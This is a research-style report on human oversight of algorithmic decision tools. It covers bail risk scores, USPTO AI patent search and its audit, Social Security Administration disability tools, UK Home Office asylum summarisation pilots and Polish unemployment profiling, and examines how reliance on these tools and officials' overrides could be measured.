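In 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to consider a risk assessment before setting bail, according to The Intercept (2020). Early results suggested that judges mostly set bail as they had before. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37.

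Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a larger effect in cases where a recommendation was most likely to matter. From June 2011, the state recommended that judges not set money bail for defendants below a certain risk score, but made no such recommendation for those above it. Albright compared how decisions changed on the two sides of the cut-off to exclude the effect of anything that applied equally to all defendants, such as a general shift toward leniency. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Judges changed their decisions even though the algorithm's predictions had not changed, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed.

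If judges had wanted only the information in the score, a recommendation based on that score should have made little difference. Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state advised release. This explanation is close to McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, bail judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly after the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the extra deference does not seem to have made the public safer.

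Kentucky's recommendations also affected Black and white defendants differently. Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the recommendations more often. The recommendations could therefore widen the racial gap in money bail even though they treated defendants with equal scores the same. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for similar selective adherence among Dutch citizens but found only weak evidence of it.

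The Kentucky results and the election results show that advice changed judges' decisions, which contradicts the idea that judges ignore risk tools. They don't show over-reliance in the strict sense, because they don't show that the judges would have decided correctly without the advice.

### The dispute over over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the court studies finds that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges do not seem to treat them as mental shortcuts. It reports that the best evidence over time, from Virginia, shows the tools' influence declining. They argue that these findings should ease legal scholars' fears that officials will defer to software and that human review will become a formality. Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), for example, drew on law and psychology to examine automation bias in public administration.

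The claim that the effects are modest has good support. Besides the Dane County trial, the review cites Viljoen and colleagues' (2019) meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts and other agencies adopted risk tools. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, so even these small reductions are uncertain.

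The claim about over-reliance is weaker because it rests largely on override rates and average effects, which cannot rule out over-reliance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also analysed cases separately according to what the PSA recommended. They found no sign that seeing the PSA made the judge better or worse at overriding it correctly, but each group of cases was smaller than the full sample, so a modest effect would have been even harder to detect.

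The two sides are also partly talking about different institutions. Ruschemeier and Hondrich write about public administration, while nearly all of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's evidence comes from American criminal courts.

### How far the findings apply

Risk scores are only moderately accurate, so judges have good reason to override them. Researchers often measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A judge using such a tool will see many high-scoring defendants who cause no trouble, so she has little chance to develop the trust that comes from watching an aid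 succeed for hours.

Better software may do little to change this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in which a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, compared with real judges' decisions. But Angelova and colleagues found that the simple points system used in the city they studied predicted misconduct almost as well as a machine-learning model. Much of what a defendant will do may be impossible to predict from his record. A tool that finds dates in a file or summarises a medical history doesn't have this limit, and could become accurate enough for officials to stop checking it.

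Judges also have unusual freedom to disagree with a score, since they can usually override it for any lawful reason. In Dane County, they had a police account and sometimes the lawyers' arguments to weigh against it. But extra evidence can't fully explain why judges override scores. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode nearly one recommendation in five, even though they generally decided from the tool's report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a prosecutor. The report did include facts that the tool had not used, such as the details of the charge, but the judges had little time and no independent investigation. They did have the authority to disagree, though the election results suggest that they used it less freely when their jobs were at stake. A benefits officer whose manager reviews every departure from the software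 may face similar pressure all year.

The form of the output also matters. A risk score leaves the decision and the reasons to the judge, who can choose a signature bond instead of cash bail with little effort. A finished draft already contains a decision and reasons, so an official who disagrees has to write new ones.

A judge at a bail hearing also cannot tell whether a forecast of someone's behaviour, such as a 70% risk, is wrong, because the outcome is not yet known. The field studies therefore provide little evidence on whether judges catch mistakes that they could have found by checking. Researchers could test this more directly by running simulated hearings with errors in the printout, such as a conviction that belongs to another person with the same name, and counting how many judges notice.

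## Audits and surveys of AI search in patent offices

A patent examiner who passes over a document in a list of search results may leave no record of doing so, even if the document should have defeated the application, whereas a judge who rejects a risk score leaves a record of the disagreement. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has given its examiners AI search tools since 2021. Federal auditors who asked what the tools achieve learned how much examiners used them and how many examiners liked them, but not whether searches had improved, because the office had not measured it.

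### What each tool does

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) released its first AI search tool, More Like This Document, in October 2021. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's 2025 audit of the office's AI tools, *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight*, the examiner picks a document she has already found and the tool lists similar ones. If she starts from the wrong document, the tool will probably list more documents like it.

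Similarity Search followed in September 2022 and starts from the application instead. Hanlon explained in a memo to examiners, *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (2025), that the tool uses the application's text and classification symbols to list similar patent documents from the United States and abroad. Examiners can set it to emphasise particular symbols, paragraphs or words. The list contains only patent documents, so examiners have to search scientific journals separately. The law firm OBWB points out in *AI Use at the USPTO* that the tool also does not use the drawings, which can show a machine more clearly than words. FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners* reports that the office has asked companies about an image search tool for examiners.

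Examiners could at first choose whether to use either tool. The USPTO's director told Congress that AI search became mandatory for every application in July 2025 (Squires, 2026, *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*). More specifically, Hanlon's memo requires Similarity Search for plant applications and for utility applications, which cover how an invention works or what it consists of. It also requires examiners to record each query with its results. The USPTO lets examiners decide whether to apply what the tool finds, so an examiner could run the search and record the results without opening any of the listed documents.

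Automatic classification, which dates from 2021, runs before an examiner sees the application. It is meant to assign symbols for the invention's subject matter and to mark those that cover what the applicant claims to have invented. The symbols come from a scheme with categories as narrow as one type of ice cream maker. The marked symbols help determine which examiner gets the application and how much time she has for it. She cannot opt out, but she can challenge a mark she thinks is wrong. The first version only added the marks, because the office stopped rolling out symbol assignment over performance and technical problems and hired a contractor to build a replacement. *USPTO Hour* (Holcombe, Vidovich and colleagues, 2025) listed automatic classification among the office's current tools in June 2025.

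A classification error can propagate to later cases. GAO explained in its 2025 report on patent examination that a misclassified application, once granted, becomes prior art under the wrong heading, where later examiners may not find it. Similarity Search also uses classification symbols, so the error could affect its results too. Examiners complained to GAO about classification, but they were criticising the whole system, which also relies on contractors, so their complaints don't show how often the software is wrong.

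By August 2025, examiners of design patents, which protect an object's appearance, could also use DesignVision. It searches design patents, trademarks and other registered designs by image. Hanlon's rule on Similarity Search does not cover design applications.

### The search pilot for applicants

In October 2025, the USPTO began offering AI search results to applicants through its Automated Search Pilot. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) describes how the pilot works. The software searches US and foreign patent documents using the application's classification, description, claims and abstract. Before examination begins, the applicant receives a ranked list of up to ten documents. The applicant can then narrow the claims, delay examination or abandon the application, but does not have to respond.

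By 16 April 2026 the office had received only 169 petitions to join the pilot, which had room for 3,200 applications, and had granted 76. Mondaq's *USPTO Launches AI-Assisted Automated Search Tool* gives the original limit as at least 1,600. The office waived the petition fee ($450 for a large company) in March and extended the deadline from April to 1 June.

IPWatchdog takes the low numbers as a sign that patent lawyers doubt the quality of the results. That may be right, but applicants had to petition on the day they filed, before they could see any results. The fee, paperwork and limits on which applications qualified could also have discouraged them. There is much less direct evidence on quality. One lawyer in the pilot commented that three of the ten documents on a list were barely relevant and that the other seven missed the invention entirely. One complaint cannot establish an error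 rate, and lawyers who received a useful list had less reason to comment.

IPWatchdog contrasts the pilot with Class ACT, which it calls a success. Class ACT, introduced in March 2026, assigns categories to trademark applications. IPWatchdog attributes the difference to the task, since a category is a limited choice that a person can verify. Someone who receives a list of ten patents can check whether each is relevant, but can't tell whether a decisive one is missing.

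### The Inspector General's audit

By July 2024, the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had spent about $71.5 million on two AI search tools, More Like This Document and Similarity Search. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the USPTO tracked how many examiners used the tools but not whether their searches had improved or expanded. A USPTO official told the auditors that the agency had broadly defined success as getting the tools into service. The USPTO had started collecting data on whether the tools led to fuller searches and less rework, but had not finished by the end of the audit.

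The auditors also surveyed examiners in August 2024. Among respondents who had used the tools, 40% were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36% with Similarity Search. Only 1,822 of the 8,805 examiners (21%) replied, so the auditors warn that the results do not generalise to the rest. Examiners with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. The auditors do not report how many of the other respondents were dissatisfied and how many had no strong opinion.

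The office sends its own survey to a representative sample of more than 700 examiners. GAO reports that in early 2024, 46% of respondents were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with their prior art search tools. Some of that dissatisfaction may have been unrelated to AI, because the question covered all search software, including keyword search, and examiners in GAO's focus groups complained of crashes and buttons that stopped working. But in comments on the office's 2023 surveys, examiners wrote that the available AI tools prolonged their work and were not yet useful.

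Examiners had nevertheless run more than 1.3 million AI queries by September 2023, about 145 per examiner in just under two years. Query counts do not show whether anyone read the results. They have been even less informative since July 2025, because examiners must run the search whether they value it or not.

The audit found the same gap in automatic classification. The original business case set a target for examiners to challenge the marks on "less than X%" of documents, but nobody replaced the X with a number. Only 56% of respondents knew the office used AI to add the marks. Examination rules make senior examiners personally responsible for reviewing an application's classification, but someone who doesn't know that software produced it has no reason to look for the kinds of mistake that software makes.

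The office accepted the auditors' recommendations but maintained that its AI practices were among the most robust in the federal government. In his 2026 testimony, Squires said AI had made the office less dependent on contractors and led examiners to cite foreign prior art more often. Foreign citations are relevant to search quality because an examiner who searches only American patents can miss an identical invention from abroad. But Squires gave no figures, and an examiner can cite a document without using it to reject anything. Foreign citations could rise simply because Similarity Search shows every examiner foreign documents.

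### Pressure to finish

GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. They said the office cared more about how many applications they completed than about how well they examined them. Examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness, but not for quality. One examiner called asking for extra time "a cardinal sin", and another had not known it was possible.

The credit system allots most of an examiner's time to the start of a case. A first decision letter earns 1.25 credits, and later steps earn at most 0.5. According to the focus groups, some applicants take advantage of this by rewriting their claims after the first rejection. One examiner said she had four hours for the second round, even when the applicant had replaced the whole set of claims. Similarity Search can produce a new list from the amended text at once, and examiners would be most tempted to rely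 on that list when they have the least time to search beyond it.

A shortage of time could make an examiner either ignore a search tool's list or depend on it. Examiners spend about 40% of their time searching, or eight hours of an average 20-hour examination. If each document takes six minutes to assess, a list of 40 takes four hours, half of the search time. An examiner who expects little from the tool will skip the list to save those hours, while one who trusts it may read the list and drop the rest of her search.

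GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026) reports that the office has tried to reduce its backlog by requiring examiners to review more applications, cutting their training and expanding the use of AI search. The number of unexamined applications fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%. Examiners left at a rate of 7.6% a year, up from 2.9% in 2020. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the measures could keep that rate high, and GAO warns of a risk to examination quality.

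High turnover matters for AI search because new examiners know less of their field's vocabulary. In the experiment with MBA students described earlier, knowing the vocabulary helped searchers find what a machine-learning tool had missed. An office that loses experienced examiners while it expands AI search may have fewer people who can tell when search results are incomplete.

### Whether the audit points to under-reliance

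Many surveyed examiners did not like the tools, and some found them a waste of time. These responses could indicate disuse, but ignoring a tool is under-reliance only if its output is correct, and the audit did not test whether the output was correct.

Suppose an earlier patent should defeat each of 100 applications, and examiners searching on their own find 50 of those earlier patents. One AI tool would list 30 of the 50 they miss, and another would list none. If examiners ignore the results, they will wrongly grant 50 patents with either tool. Ignoring the first tool is under-reliance, because using it could have prevented up to 30 of those mistakes, while ignoring the second sensibly saves time. A survey could find 36% satisfaction with either tool.

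The audit could also have missed over-reliance. An examiner who likes Similarity Search may stop searching once it returns no close matches, yet she would appear in the survey as a satisfied user. The survey took place about a year before the tool became mandatory, so it provides little evidence about examiners who now have to run it on every case.

Earlier research found that examiners made little use of the prior art that applicants supplied. American applicants must tell the office about relevant prior art they know of, and many submit long lists. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2013), in *Do applicant patent citations matter?*, followed more than a thousand cases through examination and found that examiners rarely based a rejection on these documents, relying almost exclusively on those they had found themselves.

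Examiners may be ignoring good evidence, or applicants may be supplying little that would hurt their case. Examiners told GAO that some applicants submit large volumes of documents knowing that nobody will have time to read them all. Officials suggested that applicants may submit so much because they fear being accused of hiding something.

Ignoring these lists may make little difference to most examiners' decisions. In 2024 the office's research unit, which consisted of 36 experienced examiners, had one group decide whether applications were patentable without looking at the documents the applicants had listed. These examiners then read the documents and could revise their decisions. In preliminary results that GAO reports, about 93% of them did not change their first decision letter.

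The test was very small, and examiners who had already reached a decision may have been reluctant to reopen it. The remaining 7% could also matter a great deal. If supplied documents changed only 2% of first decisions, they would affect about 9,500 of the roughly 475,000 applications the office received in fiscal year 2025.

Examiners might use AI results more than an applicant's list because the software has no stake in the outcome and ranks the documents. But it works from the applicant's wording, so the applicant can still influence what the examiner sees. If examiners distrust any list they did not compile, AI search will add little, however good it becomes. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat's findings make this plausible, but predate the tools.

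### Plans for AI in claim analysis and rejections

Lass's *AI Usage by USPTO Employees* describes an internal USPTO memo that banned staff from using generative AI for any purpose because of concerns about security and bias, though they could still use Similarity Search. The office has since loosened the ban. *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout*, by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, reports that the office gave supervisors an approved generative tool in the summer of 2025 to find out whether it improved quality and saved time. Examiners still could not use generative AI for official examination.

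The planned uses cover most of what an examiner does. The tool would help interpret the claims, summarise the invention and match each part of a claim to a passage in an earlier patent. It would also suggest combinations of earlier documents and draft the argument that they make the invention obvious. In March 2026, Squires told Congress that the office had added three improved versions of Similarity Search in February and was developing tools to write and review decision letters. Robertson (2026) reported in *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* that further tools for search and for work before examination would reach examiners within weeks.

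By October 2026 the office was discussing AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own. Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, quotes Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, as saying that agents could shorten the review process to one year. The average had been 27.9 months in February. Schindler explained that "you can pick up the phone and have conversations", but it is unclear from this what the agents would do and what the examiner would check.

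Whether examiners form a view before or after seeing the software's output would affect how independently they judge. When the office asked companies for information about AI tools in June 2025, Holcombe and colleagues presented several possible uses. In one, the examiner supplies her own analysis and a short description of the relevant prior art, and the software turns them into a complete decision letter. Like the Texas judge described earlier, she would have reached a conclusion before seeing a draft. In another, the software searches for prior art and compares it with the claims. An examiner who starts from its results has no view of her own to check them against, and will not see what the search missed.

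Applicants will contest many of the mistakes in draft rejections, though some may narrow a claim unnecessarily because arguing costs too much. They have no reason to complain when the software misses a valid ground for rejection. An office that judged drafting tools by the number of complaints would therefore miss most wrongful grants.

### How to find out whether AI search prevents wrongful grants

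Hanlon's recording rule has made one useful source of data possible. The recorded search history lists all the documents that the query retrieved. Suppose an earlier patent should defeat an application, and someone later identifies it. The file then allows four combinations:

| | On the AI list | Not on the AI list |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner used it to reject the claims | The list may have helped | Her own search found it |
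| Examiner granted the patent | She overlooked or misjudged a useful result | The tool missed it, and so did she |

Many cases in the lower left would suggest under-reliance on the tool, or too little time to read. Cases in the lower right may be errors of omission caused by the tool, but only if the examiner would have found the document without it. The table cannot show whether she would have, because many examiners also missed documents before AI search existed.

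Filling in the table requires finding the decisive documents, and legal challenges identify some of them. Competitors can ask the office's appeal board to cancel a patent, and Squires reports that the office has invited them to explain how they found their evidence. Their answers could show which kinds of search succeed where the examiner's failed. But challengers choose patents that are worth the expense, and they filed only about 1,400 petitions in fiscal year 2025, whereas the office granted about 365,000 patents in the previous year.

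Trends in these challenges would be a poor test of AI search. In 2025 the office changed who decides whether a challenge can go ahead, and on what grounds, so the number of cancelled patents could fall even if searching doesn't improve. Rerunning the tool on old cases could also mislead. According to The National Law Review, the models behind the pilot were trained partly on citations between patent documents. If those included the citations in the test cases, the tool would already have been trained on some of the answers.

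A fresh search of randomly chosen patents would avoid the bias in legal challenges. The office's quality reviewers already check a random sample of completed work. The office reported that 84% of patents met all four legal requirements for fiscal year 2023, but these requirements also cover matters such as clarity, so the other 16% is not a measure of missed prior art. For the fresh search, reviewers would need more time than the examiner had, and would have to work without her AI list to avoid missing the same documents. A search by the European or Japanese patent office on the same invention could be another check if its examiners worked independently.

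To isolate the tool's effect, the office would also have to vary how examiners use it. It could randomly assign applications to two groups. In one, the examiner would see the AI list from the start, as now. In the other, she would search and record a provisional decision first, as the research unit's examiners did, then see the list and be allowed to revise her decision. The provisional decision would show what she would have done without the tool, and any revision would show what the list added. Reviewers who did not know which group a case came from would then search for anything she had missed.

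Such a trial would have to be large, because most grants are presumably correct. Suppose that examiners wrongly grant 8% of patents because they miss prior art, and that AI search reduces this to 6%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, the number of patents needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.08 − 0.06)² ≈ 2,550

Fresh searches of 5,100 patents, at ten hours each, would take 51,000 hours, or a little under six hours for each of the office's examiners. That is a lot of time, but the office spent $71.5 million on the tools without finding out whether they worked. The reviewers should also check a sample of refused applications, since a tool that supplies more documents could lead examiners to reject good inventions as well as bad ones.

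## Usage and override records in benefits and immigration agencies

Patent examiners use AI mainly to search. Benefits and immigration agencies also use it to choose which cases to handle first, summarise evidence, check officials' written decisions, and sort people into categories. Some of these agencies have published how much time a tool saved or how often staff changed its result. Neither figure measures how many of the software's mistakes the staff caught.

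### Three tools at the Social Security Administration

*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses the US Social Security Administration as a case study in how a government agency can govern AI. The agency has tools for sorting new disability claims, finding medical evidence and checking written decisions.

The Social Security Administration (2024) describes the sorting tool, Quick Disability Determinations, as a predictive model that identifies new applications that are highly likely to be approved and have medical evidence readily available. Staff can then handle these claims sooner. The model's scores draw on application forms that millions of people have completed.

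An official who relied too much on this model might approve a claim that did not qualify because the model had predicted an approval. The mistake would probably go unnoticed, since a claimant who has won has no reason to appeal. When the model misses a strong claim, the main harm is delay. The warehouse worker with the 900-page file would probably wait in the ordinary queue because her evidence is hard to assemble. An official might also assume that her claim was weak because the model had not identified it as a likely approval.

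The agency routinely refines the model. If officials approved selected claims too readily and the agency used those approvals to refine the model, the model would seem more accurate than it was.

The search tool, IMAGEN, analyses the text of health records to help adjudicators find relevant medical reports, visits and lab results, according to *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* by ACT-IAC, an American association of government and industry technologists. The federal government is paying to improve it, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. Like any search aid, it could lead to errors of omission if an adjudicator read only what it found.

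Adjudicators at the hearings and appeals levels use the third tool, Insight, to check their decisions before a case goes to a colleague or the claimant. According to ACT-IAC's *Insight*, the tool analyses the text of a decision and other case data, and alerts the adjudicator to possible quality problems.

### Checking a draft and writing one

Insight checks a draft that a person has written. If it misses an error, the adjudicator's decision is no worse than it would have been without the software, provided she was as careful as usual. A drafting tool writes the draft for a person to check, so if the tool makes an error, the decision will be wrong unless the adjudicator notices.

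Suppose adjudicators write 1,000 decisions, and 100 contain a serious error. Alerts help them correct half of the errors, but false alarms lead them to spoil nine sound decisions. That leaves 59 flawed decisions instead of 100. A checking tool can still do harm, though, if people write less carefully because they expect it to find their mistakes.

If the adjudicators become careless and make 140 errors but still correct half, 79 flawed decisions remain, which is fewer than without the software. But the software may be unable to detect the extra errors. A decision that never mentions the surgeon's letter can look complete and consistent, so a tool that works mainly from the decision's text might not flag it. If the adjudicators corrected none of the 40 extra errors, 99 flawed decisions would remain, and the benefit would almost disappear.

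The adjudicator's independence also depends on who wrote the draft. An adjudicator who writes her own decision has studied the file before she sees an alert, but a judge who receives a decision writer's draft may not have studied it. If the draft triggers no alerts, she has one more reason to assume that the draft is sound.

### AI summaries for asylum caseworkers

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has tested two tools that write text for caseworkers. One uses a language model to summarise the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. The other is a search assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives these figures:

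| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The Home Office ran each pilot in two offices that happened to be available, and caseworkers logged their own cases. The time savings could therefore partly reflect differences between the groups or inaccurate reporting.

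The 23 minutes saved on transcripts was a 32% reduction, which implies that caseworkers took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The summary may have helped them recall the case and navigate the transcript faster, as some said in interviews. They may also have read less of the transcript, which would raise more concern about over-reliance, but the average time doesn't show which explanation is right.

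### Faulty summaries and the missing test

Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases as usual. The check protected applicants, but it also meant the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would catch a faulty summary.

If the Home Office dropped the specialists' check and the error rate stayed the same, about one in eleven summaries would reach a caseworker with a fault. If it kept the check, specialists would spend time that is not counted in the pilot's 23-minute saving. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with a long transcript, the department would lose staff time overall.

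Caseworkers would also have found the summaries slow to check, because the summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. In Lijo's model, slower checking gives a worker less reason to look for errors. The Los Angeles court's assistant reduced this problem by linking to the original pages.

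The Home Office tried to measure decision quality by having assessors review a sample of decisions from both groups. The assessors upheld a similar proportion in each group and did not attribute any of the faults they found to the summaries. The department concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality", but it did not publish the number of decisions reviewed or the proportion upheld.

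The data could not have supported such a firm conclusion in any case. Even if the assessors had reviewed every case logged in the summary pilot and upheld about 80% in each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about nine percentage points in either direction. The summaries could have made one decision in twenty worse without the assessors detecting it. The specialists had also already removed the faulty summaries they found, so the result provides little evidence of how decisions would fare without their checks.

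The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers who had used the summaries and ten who had used the search assistant to look for over-reliance. None of the 11 thought the summary had influenced their decision, or that it could. This is weak evidence because people are often unaware of such influence. The pilots in the false fire-warning trials, for example, gave an account that did not match what they had done.

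Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey after the first phase, six were not fully confident in the summaries and only 11 thought they contained the right amount of information, judging by the published percentages. Seventeen wanted to keep using the tool.

The evaluation of the search assistant relied even more on users' opinions. Users reported that the assistant gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of those surveyed were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately. But a caseworker who receives a clear answer may not know that the assistant missed another relevant passage. The Home Office tried to limit this risk by requiring caseworkers to open the full note.

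### From pilot to wider use

The Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the search assistant has become available to all asylum decision-makers. In answers to Parliament in March 2026, Norris, the responsible minister, described both tools as pilots and cited the time savings again (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Asked the next month how the department was monitoring the tools' early use, Norris said that the summary tool's designers had followed the "human in the loop" principle, so caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim.

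That principle determines who makes the decision, but not how much of the evidence that person reads. A caseworker could make every decision herself and still rely on a summary that omits the applicant's most important answer.

According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British source of immigration law news, both tools create new text for the caseworker instead of only organising the existing sources. She may read a summary instead of the applicant's own words, whereas an index would direct her to them. The difference could decide a claim that depends on exactly what the applicant said, such as whether he saw the men who attacked his house or only heard them.

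### Recommendations for immigration enforcement

The Home Office also has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, it automatically selects migrants and recommends them for immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group obtained some documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests.

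The ICO, which enforces Britain's data protection and freedom of information laws, ruled on one request for documents about IPIC. It allowed the Home Office to keep the remaining redactions in the documents it had released, under an exemption that protects the operation of immigration controls.

In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second Home Office tool, used to review electronic monitoring. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* contends that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review, and that people cannot challenge the tools effectively because the Home Office does not tell them enough. Computer Weekly reports that the group also claims "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

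These are a complainant's allegations, and the ease of accepting a tool's recommendations is not proof that officials accept bad ones. Testing the claim would require data on how many recommendations officials rejected and how long they spent on each, along with an independent review of a sample of accepted cases. The review is the most important, because officials may agree often only because the recommendations are sound.

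IPIC could also affect people it does not recommend. If officials work through its list in order, someone entitled to a favourable decision may wait longer because the software gave their case a low priority. No official would have accepted or rejected a recommendation for that person, so a count of overrides would not include the delay.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Poland has published override figures, which are missing for the British tools. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The software used a simple formula to score the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as the person's age and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview.

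The profile determined what help a person could ask for. People in the second profile had access to the widest range of help. About a third of unemployed people were in the third profile, which excluded them from regular training and employment programmes and left them with little or no support. They could not appeal against their profile.

A counsellor could accept the profile that the software assigned without justifying it, but had to type a justification to change it. When she changed a profile, the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes. The ministry could inspect these records.

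Counsellors seldom made such changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a 2015 ministry document that puts the figure at 0.58% of all profiling cases. Profiling had begun only the year before, so this figure covers the tool's early period. The same researchers later found a higher rate, though still below 4%, in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022). The rate may have risen over time, or the two figures may count cases differently.

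Both figures are far lower than the 18% of recommendations that bail judges overrode in the American city that Angelova and colleagues studied. But the ministry also found that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with a change rate of 0.58% of profiles, because there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014, and a counsellor who profiled that many would change only one or two profiles at that rate. The share of counsellors who had ever overridden the software therefore makes its use seem much less automatic than the share of profiles changed does.

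### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

Counsellors had to give a justification only when they disagreed with the software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the low override rate partly to this requirement, because giving a justification took time and could attract the ministry's attention.

The time needed to write a justification would have mattered because interviews were so short. They averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of those in 2015 took four minutes or less, which allows at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. If a justification took four minutes to write, changing a profile would at least double the time a counsellor spent on most people.

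The rule may have discouraged careless changes as well as sound ones, as the extra work did in Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment. A low override rate alone therefore does not show that the rule made decisions worse.

The warning and the threat of inspection also fit McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame. A counsellor who accepted a wrong profile could blame the formula, but if she changed it, her written reasons would be on record. The ministry's figures cannot show how much of the reluctance came from the risk of blame and how much from the extra work.

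Excessive trust in the software does not explain the pattern well. In an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called the profiling tool useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it.

Another possible reason is that changing a profile often achieved little. Job centres did not have enough money to help everyone who qualified, so a person moved from the third profile to the second might still receive nothing. Centres also earned extra funding for good results, which gave staff a reason to choose people likely to find work anyway. A counsellor might reasonably decide that an override was not worth the effort, even when she thought the profile was wrong.

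Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research on over-reliance concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which officials work. Her study of the Polish system identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as four kinds of influence on oversight. Training counsellors to be sceptical would therefore have done little for those who already considered the software useless but had four minutes for each person and a ministry checking every change.

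### Overrides that leave no trace

Counsellors could also influence the result without changing the profile afterwards, because they decided how to ask each question and which of the listed answers to enter. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from unemployed people to stop them from tailoring their answers. As a result, unemployed people could not see or correct what the counsellor had chosen.

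Counsellors often had to interpret the answers. One question, about why the person found it difficult to take up work, offered 22 reasons, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. A counsellor explained that for a homeless person she might select "too much competition" if the main obstacle was the lack of an address, or a lack of job-seeking skills if it was personal hygiene. Other questions were about what a person would do to find work, and many people gave conditional answers. Someone might agree to move abroad for a good salary but not for a low one, and the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as being ready to move.

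A counsellor who knew how the answers affected the score could use this freedom to get the profile she wanted. The software would then record agreement, even though she had made the decision herself. The 2022 study found that staff did work around the algorithm without openly correcting it, so some of the cases in which counsellors seemed to defer were independent decisions.

Counsellors' independent decisions were not always better than the software's. Counsellors described making sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever their score, which excluded them from regular programmes because of a circumstance that the formula did not include. GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the claimant's expectations, which could have the opposite effect. The ministry's handbook told counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude did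 not seem to match their answers, so some recorded overrides may reflect suspicion of the claimant more than doubt about the software.

### What a low override rate can establish

A very low override rate limits how many of the tool's errors the overrides could have corrected. If r is the override rate and a is the tool's accuracy, the catch rate, c, cannot be higher than

c ≤ r / (1 − a)

Counsellors have to change a wrong profile to correct it, so a low override rate limits how many errors they could have corrected. Suppose 10% of the profiles were wrong. With an override rate of 0.58%, recorded changes could have corrected at most 5.8% of the errors, even if every change was right. With a rate of 4%, the maximum would be 40%. A high override rate sets no such limit, so the frequent overrides by American judges leave more room for disagreement about how well they catch mistakes.

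The limit applies only to errors that remained in the software's result. When a counsellor chose an answer to prevent a wrong profile, she corrected the error before it appeared. But she was unlikely to notice an error in the result if she had caused it by entering a wrong answer after a 15-second question. Her review was not independent of the tool's mistakes, because she had supplied much of its information.

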